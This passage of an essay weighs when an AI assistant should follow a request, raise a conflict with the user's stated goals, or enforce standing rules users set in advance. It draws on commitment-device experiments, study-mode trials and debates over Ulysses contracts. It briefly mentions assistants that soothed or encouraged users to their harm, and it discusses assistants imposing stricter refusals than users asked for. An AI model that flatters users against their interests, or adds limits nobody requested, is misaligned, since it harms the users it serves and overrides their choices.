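One could accept all of this and still think an assistant should follow requests unless a safety rule prevents it. This keeps assistants useful and predictable and spares people unwanted moralising. The assistant would give the late worker the plan and nothing else. That is stricter than OpenAI's Model Spec, under which an assistant should briefly mention when a conversation conflicts with the user's long-term goals. The weakness of this view is that it treats the latest request as the user's only instruction, even though the worker also chose to tell the assistant about the resolution.

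Another view is that assistants should be fiduciaries, bound to serve the user's interests as a lawyer serves a client's. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Jacob Erickson argues that companies take on this duty when they design assistants to behave like trusted advisers and invite people to confide in them. In reply to objections, he says that the duty can fall on the companies even if a tool can't owe anyone loyalty, and that it is practical because law firms and medical practices manage it. A fiduciary assistant would keep confidences, disclose conflicts of interest and sometimes gently challenge an impulse.

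Loyalty rules out serving someone else at the user's expense, but it doesn't settle what the user's interest is. A loyal adviser could tell the person working late to sleep or to protect their job. Erickson accepts that "best interest" depends partly on culture and leaves open how to reconcile cultural differences with universal rights. The fiduciary view is more useful for deciding whose interests may count than for deciding when to raise a conflict.

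The most ambitious proposal is to train assistants for users' long-run well-being. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) calls for every provider to offer at least one mode trained this way that users can opt into. Users would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. When the assistant pushed back, it would briefly explain why, citing the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it.

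Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about a romantic interest's ambiguous signals. "They're probably just busy" is a fine answer once, but repeated over several weeks it can keep the person from facing the situation. Ratings of single replies don't capture this effect. Anderson and colleagues would therefore also measure regret, clarity and progress towards goals days or weeks later, and eventually train on those results where researchers had validated them.

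Critics may object that such measurements are noisy and intrusive, or that the idea is paternalistic. The paper responds that follow-ups should be voluntary and collect little data, and that companies already optimise for engagement, which also affects people's lives and gets less scrutiny. It acknowledges that the defaults and labels of an opt-in mode can still steer people. A harder problem is that an assistant rewarded for low regret could learn to make people content with whatever happened, like the one that soothed Alice instead of helping her eat well. Letting users control the mode doesn't remove that incentive.

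These views differ over the same few quantities. Following requests means setting *b* near zero except where safety is at stake. Under the fiduciary view, nobody else's gain may influence *b* or *c*, while the well-being view calls for finding out what *b* really is. An assistant can combine them by following requests and briefly mentioning serious conflicts by default, acting loyally towards everyone, and coaching only those who ask. *Positive Alignment* supports leaving that choice to users. It contrasts "consented guidance", which people authorise, with "technocratic imposition", and accepts that some will want a system that just follows instructions.

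### Harder cases

All this assumes a capable adult and an assistant with no stake in the answer. Suppose a 15-year-old who has said they want more sleep asks for a plan to revise all night before an exam. The assistant has more reason to speak, because the user has less experience of the consequences and shares responsibility for such choices with their parents. But a lecture is even less likely to work than with an adult. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* reports that in several studies younger people showed more reactance than older ones. The assistant should probably raise the conflict more readily than it would with an adult, but just as gently, perhaps by offering to fit the most important topics in before midnight. The assistant often won't know the user's age, and treating everyone as a child to be safe would be paternalistic towards adults.

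In an acute crisis, the sequence no longer applies. If a user asks for a letter that reads like a goodbye and hints at suicide, the benefit of speaking could be a thousand times the harm of speaking needlessly, which puts the threshold for speaking at a probability of about 0.1%. The assistant should first ask about suicide, refuse to help with self-harm and point to people who can help immediately. It also shouldn't drop the subject after one "I'm fine". Mistaken concern still has a downside, because someone writing a sad short story will not want a helpline in every reply.

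Some crises develop over days. Anderson and colleagues describe news reports of people who became absorbed in an exciting theory and stopped sleeping while an assistant kept encouraging them. They recommend a gradual response. The assistant slows down, names the pattern, asks whether the user wants a different kind of help, and then suggests outside support more strongly if the pattern continues. Planning one all-nighter before a deadline is ordinary, but if a user is planning a fifth in a row and is increasingly certain of having made a world-changing discovery, the assistant has reason to raise the subject again even if the user dismissed it the first time.

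Impaired judgement is harder to recognise. *Combodied Agents* (Ding, Wang et al., 2026) gives the example of an older person who misses a dose of medicine. They may have forgotten, be confused, have side effects or have decided not to take it. Another reminder helps only if they forgot, and could amount to harassment if they have refused. The assistant should therefore find out what happened before choosing how to help, much as Mill's passer-by would check whether the man knows the bridge is damaged.

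When the assistant can't find out whether a request conflicts with the user's deeper goals, it should prefer a step that the user can undo. If someone who seems drunk asks it to send a furious email to their boss, it can offer to save the message as a draft and bring it up in the morning. Often the only evidence will be a few typos, so if the user says they are sober and want it sent, the assistant has little reason to refuse. It would have much more reason if the user had just described drinking a bottle of whisky.

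The last difficulty concerns operators, the businesses that build assistants into their products. Suppose the late worker uses an assistant that their employer provides, and the employer has told it never to discourage overtime. The employer gains if the user works all night, so the assistant's silence about the resolution no longer shows respect for the user's choice. Erickson wants companies to disclose such conflicts, remove them or, if they are serious enough, have the assistant decline to answer and explain why. For example, a service with funding from payday lenders would have to disclose this when a user asked about business loans.

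Disclosure is the easiest of these remedies and the weakest, since people can know about an influence and still go along with it. Removing the conflict works better when possible. An employer may reasonably limit a work assistant to work, but should then tell staff that it won't track their personal goals. The employer should not let the assistant remember those goals and mention them only when they give staff a reason to stay late.

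## Letting users set the terms in advance

A user can spare an assistant much of this guesswork by giving it a standing instruction, a rule set in advance for how to treat later requests. Suppose the late worker writes on a Sunday afternoon, "If I ask for help with work after nine, remind me that I wanted to stop." When the assistant does so at 11 p.m. on Tuesday, the user has already stated the goal and asked the assistant to raise the conflict.

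Holding the worker to this rule need not be paternalistic in Gerald Dworkin's sense, because the worker consented to it and the assistant speaks up at the worker's request, regardless of its own view of night work. But the worker has now given two conflicting instructions, and the stricter the rule, the more it matters which one the assistant follows.

### From a remembered goal to a locked door

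The table orders the main forms from weakest to strongest.

| Form | What the worker says on Sunday | What the assistant says at 11 p.m. on Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered goal | "I'm trying to stop work at nine." | "Here's the plan." (It may mention the goal.) |
| Reminder | "If I ask for work help after nine, remind me." | "You asked me to remind you that you wanted to stop at nine. Here's the plan." |
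| Delay | "After nine, make me wait ten minutes." | "You asked me to wait. I'll write the plan at 11:10 if you still want it." |
| Refusal the worker can lift | "After nine, say no unless I type 'deadline'." | "You asked me not to help with work now. Type 'deadline' and I'll start." |
| Refusal the worker can't lift for a time | "No work help from nine to seven until the end of March, whatever I say." | "You asked me not to help before seven, even if you changed your mind." |

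An assistant that only remembers a worker's goal still has to decide whether to bring it up. Agreeing on a reminder in advance removes that decision, and the worker can set it up in one sentence.

A delay works well for urges that soon pass. Ten minutes may be enough for someone who opened the laptop out of habit to close it again, but a worker with a report due at eight will just start ten minutes later. Delays work better for sending messages than for writing them. An assistant that holds angry emails until morning usually causes the sender little trouble.

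Suppose a worker tells an assistant to refuse to help them work late unless they enter a password. The worker can still work late, but only by making a deliberate choice. The assistant must then accept the password. If it first asks "Are you sure?" three times, it has replaced the worker's rule with a stricter one of its own.

Only the strongest form overrides what the worker wants at 11 p.m. Even that form is milder than it sounds as long as the assistant withholds only its own help, because the worker can still plan the night on paper or open another chatbot.

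### What happens when people bind themselves

Economists use the term "commitment device" for an arrangement that restricts a person's own later choices or makes some of them harder or more expensive. The best field experiments on these devices concern money and smoking.

*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) tested a savings account with a rural bank in the Philippines. The account locked up a client's deposits until a date the client had chosen or until the savings reached an amount the client had chosen. It paid the same interest as an ordinary account, so the lock was its main attraction. Of the 710 clients offered the account, 202 (28%) opened one. Women who were impatient about money today but patient about the same choice six months away were about 16 percentage points more likely to open one, which suggests that some of them knew they would be tempted. There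 was no clear link for men.

After a year, savings in the group assigned to the offer had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in a control group. That was 81% of clients' average savings beforehand, though the estimate is imprecise. A separate group got only a visit encouraging them to save in their ordinary accounts, and the average change in their savings was not statistically different from that of the offer group. But clients assigned to the offer were 5.6 percentage points more likely than those in the visit-only group to have increased their savings at all. The lock therefore probably had some effect beyond that of encouragement, but it is hard to say how much.

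Many clients got little from the account. After a year, half of the accounts still held only the minimum opening deposit of 100 pesos. Of the 62 clients who had locked their money until it reached a target amount, only six had reached it, and the rest could withdraw their money only in an emergency. Clients who chose a date did better. In the first year, 110 of their accounts matured, and clients left the money in 109 of them. They may have liked the arrangement or just been slow to change it.

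*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) tested a harsher contract with the same bank. Smokers deposited their own money for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. The bank returned the money if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed. Of the 781 smokers offered the contract, 83 (11%) signed.

Six months after the contracts ended, the bank ran a surprise test. Smokers who had been offered a contract were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than a control group, in which roughly 9% to 15% passed. Both ranges depend on how the researchers counted people who didn't take the test. The effect is large given how few people signed and that nobody still had money at stake. Part of it may come from the bank employee who visited most clients every week to collect deposits. About 12% of smokers signed when the offer included visits, compared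 with 4% when it did not. The paper discloses that Karlan was president of a company that offers such contracts online and that Zinman advised it.

Of the 83 people who signed, 54 failed the six-month test and forfeited about 277 pesos on average, roughly a tenth of a month's income. Only seven of those 54 passed the later test. Some clients said they had spent less on cigarettes, which would have offset part of the loss.

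*When Commitment Fails* (John, 2018) found a similar problem among low-income savers who chose their own schedule of regular deposits and a penalty for missing it. Of these clients, 55% defaulted and paid the penalty, which was typically about a day's income, according to a World Bank blog post that John published as Anett Hofmann. The offer raised average savings by $14 in four and a half months, four times as much as an account with restricted withdrawals, yet the typical client seems to have ended up worse off. John suggests that the penalties may have been too weak to change what people did. A standing instruction can fail in the same way if the late worker waits out a ten-minute delay every night and still works until two, losing ten minutes as well as sleep.

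People also agree to commitments they may not want. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues offered people contracts about gym attendance. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more often also accepted one to go less often. Making people more aware of their own inconsistency reduced demand, and the researchers estimate that offering the contracts left people worse off overall. An assistant that asks "Shall I hold you to that?" should therefore give little weight to a quick yes. Users who propose a rule themselves, or confirm it a day later, give better evidence that they mean it.

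Looser arrangements can also last. Ashraf and colleagues describe Save More Tomorrow, a plan in which American employees agreed to save part of their future pay rises and could change their minds at any time. Members' savings rose from 3.5% to 13.6% of income over 40 months. They had chosen to join, and inertia probably kept many in, so this doesn't prove locks are unnecessary. J-PAL (2021), a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programmes, reviewed 12 randomised evaluations of commitment savings products and concluded that no single design suits everyone.

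A refusal the worker can lift will sometimes fail, but it can still do more good than one they can't lift. Suppose, for illustration, that on eight of ten late nights the worker would be glad the next day to have stopped, and that stopping on each of those nights is worth 1. On the other two the deadline is real, and missing it counts as −5. A refusal the worker can't lift scores 8 − 10 = −2. One that the worker lifts on both deadline nights and four of the others scores 4.

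### When a student asks for the answer

AI companies have taken this idea furthest in education. A student might tell an assistant on Monday that they want to understand quadratic equations, then ask it late on Thursday for the answer to a homework question.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an AI assistant gives students the answers they ask for. They randomly assigned nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey to practise mathematics with one of two GPT-4 chatbots or without AI. One chatbot worked like ordinary ChatGPT. The other, a tutor version designed with input from teachers, gave hints instead of answers. All the students then took an exam without AI.

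| Compared with students who had no AI | Plain chatbot | Tutor version |
|---|---|---|
| Grades during practice | 48% higher | 127% higher |
| Grades on the later exam | 17% lower | About the same |

The plain chatbot helped students finish their exercises but left them less able to do the next ones alone. Knowledge at Wharton's *Without Guardrails, Generative AI Can Harm Education* adds that students who used AI were too optimistic about how much they had learned, so they would have had trouble noticing the harm. The tutor version largely prevented that harm but did not make students better at mathematics than a textbook and notes did. The researchers chose who got the tutor, so the experiment shows what withholding answers can do but not whether students would ask for that restriction or keep to it.

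Ordinary chatbots don't always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and allowed any AI tool in a random half of the sessions. Students with AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an immediate test without it, and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most of those who used AI asked it to explain things and kept their gains, but the 9% who mainly had it write for them did not. Students chose how to use AI, so other differences between them may explain part of this gap. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* describes a similar pattern in an experiment by Anthropic. People who learned programming skills with AI scored 17% worse on later tests overall, but those who used it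 to understand the task did not show this decline.

A restriction on answers is therefore most useful to students who would otherwise copy them, and those students have the strongest motive to remove it. The companies' learning modes make that easy. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a ChatGPT setting that replaces quick answers with guiding questions, hints and quizzes. Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025) reports that a student who asks for the answer outright gets a reminder that working it out is a better way to learn. The student can also switch the mode off with a click in the middle of a conversation. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Launches Study Mode in ChatGPT to Promote Active Learning* mentions a similar mode for Claude and quotes an instructional designer's warning that students under deadline pressure may opt out.

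When ChatGPT's study mode launched, parents had no way to keep a child in it, according to BGR's *ChatGPT's Study Mode Only Works If You Stop Cheating*. OpenAI has since added firmer options for teenagers. *오픈AI '청소년' vs 구글 '대학생'⋯AI 격전지 된 교실* (최, 2026) describes a setting in ChatGPT for Teens, released in August 2026, that makes study mode the default at particular times of day. A student who switches this on for weekday evenings has given a standing instruction. If a parent does it, the rule is the parent's, and it has to be justified by the child's age instead of the child's consent. *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026) announced in November that Google was bringing its comparable mode, Guided Learning, to Search and Google Classroom.

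There is still little evidence that these modes work. In October 2025, *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* noted that nobody had systematically evaluated them in live classrooms. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports a randomised study of more than 300 college students preparing for two exams. Students with access to study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics than a group without AI, but in neuroscience the difference was indistinguishable from zero. Technical problems affected how long some students studied, and students differed in how much they used the mode during the sessions, which lasted about 40 minutes.

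The comparison group in OpenAI's study used ordinary search and video, with AI summaries turned off. Contractor and Reyes found that plain ChatGPT can also beat studying without AI, so the microeconomics result doesn't show that the guiding questions helped. To test that, researchers would have to compare study mode with plain ChatGPT and record how often students left study mode. OpenAI is now studying learning over several months among nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18.

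### Why the earlier self should bind the later one

A student who switches study mode off, or the late worker who wants to lift a ban, can fairly ask why their earlier wish should override their current one. Psychiatrists and philosophers have argued for decades about a more serious version of this question. Someone with bipolar disorder may know that in a manic episode they will feel wonderful, spend their savings and refuse treatment. While well, they can write an advance directive that asks doctors to treat them during an episode even if they object. This is called a Ulysses contract, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens' song, and told them to ignore his pleas to be released.

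The basic objection dates to 1651, when Thomas Hobbes argued that whoever can bind can also release, so a person bound only to himself is not bound at all. If the worker made the rule, the worker can cancel it at 11 p.m. The economist Thomas Schelling added that we have no general reason to side with the earlier self. He discussed a woman who asks her doctor before childbirth to withhold anaesthetic, then demands it during labour. She may have lost her resolve, or she may have learned how much it hurts. Likewise, the worker on Tuesday night knows that the client wants the report at eight, which the worker did not know on Sunday.

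The most widely accepted reply appeals to decision-making capacity, the ability to understand and weigh the relevant facts. The patient had it when writing the directive and lacks it during the episode, so the doctors follow the only competent decision they have. In a British survey that Tania Gergel and colleagues published in 2021, most respondents with bipolar disorder supported such directives, mainly because they knew that illness distorted their thinking. But this reply mostly doesn't apply to AI assistants, because a tired worker or a student who is sick of algebra is still competent. An assistant may be justified in slowing such users down, but not in ignoring them.

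The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Dworkin of the three conditions) gave a broader answer, which he applied to people with dementia. He argued that people have an interest in shaping their lives as a whole, so their considered decisions about their own future deserve respect even after they stop caring about them. The law professor Rebecca Dresser replied that honoring such decisions can sacrifice someone who is content now to the values of someone who no longer exists in the same form. On Dworkin's view, a rule has more authority if it expresses something central to the person's life. "I promised my daughter I'd be home in the evenings" therefore has more authority than "I should probably work less", though either can go out of date.

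Others argue that doctors did right by their patients if the patients are usually grateful once they recover. But the treatment or the assistant may have produced the gratitude, as in Alice's case. Gratitude is therefore more useful for deciding whether to renew a rule than for justifying its use at the time.

Each of these arguments leaves room for the earlier self to be wrong, and that suggests some safeguards for any rule stronger than a reminder:

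- **An expiry date.** The worker's ban ends on 31 March unless they renew it, so a rule they have outgrown lapses without an argument.
- **A cooling-off period.** A new ban starts the next day, and the worker can cancel it before then. This protects people from rules they make in a burst of guilt at 2 a.m.
- **Easy review.** The worker can see every rule on one page, in their own words, and change it at a calm time such as any weekday before six.
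- **No binding in emergencies.** If the worker says something serious has happened, the assistant helps at once.

The Philippine savings account had an emergency exception, but clients needed a hospital bill, a death certificate or proof of moving away to use it. Nobody did in the first six months. An assistant can't sensibly demand paperwork at 11 p.m., so it has to take the user's word, and anyone willing to lie can lift any refusal. That seems acceptable, because having to type "This is an emergency" to finish a slide deck at least makes the user notice that it isn't one.

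The case for an assistant refusing a competent adult in a way they cannot override is weak. It is strongest when the rule is narrow and short-lived, and when the user has already broken gentler versions and asked for a firmer one.

### When the assistant can enforce the rule

Until recently an assistant could do little more than decline to help, and it forgot the rule when the conversation ended. With long-term memory, a rule set on Sunday can still apply on Tuesday. The assistant can also report that the worker has lifted the ban on nine of the last ten nights, which is a good reason to revise or drop it. Jalloh (2026), in *Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini All Shipped New Features Nobody Announced*, reports that Claude's monthly recap, Reflect, left beta in November 2026 and appears only when memory is on. A recap like that would be a natural place to ask whether to keep each rule. Users who turn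 memory off may also switch off their rules without realising it, so the assistant should tell them.

Access to the user's accounts makes a bigger difference. Jalloh also reports that Claude can now save files from a conversation to apps the user has linked, including Google Drive. An assistant with wider permissions could hold the worker's outgoing email until seven or block the folder that contains the report, and the worker could no longer get round the rule by opening another chatbot. This might help people for whom gentler rules have failed, but it also makes each mistake more serious. If the assistant wrongly treats a message to a child's school as work, a form arrives late. If it blocks the report, the client and the worker's colleagues, who never agreed to the rule, suffer too.

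It also matters who can set and remove a rule. In the savings trial, most clients bought a locked money box that only the bank could open, but it was flimsy enough to break. Users may have no similar way to break an assistant's rule, and the assistant's maker can change how the rule works with an update. A controlling partner who knows the worker's password could also write "Don't let me message anyone after nine", and the assistant would enforce it as the worker's own wish. Before enforcing a strict rule, an assistant should therefore confirm it with the user on more than one occasion and show them how to remove it without the assistant's help.

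An assistant should ask separately for permission to remind someone and permission to lock them out. It can often do what the user wants by restricting only its own actions. If the worker says, "Don't let me email clients after midnight", and later asks the assistant to send a client an email at 1 a.m., it can save the email as a draft and tell them where it is, without restricting their ordinary mail app.
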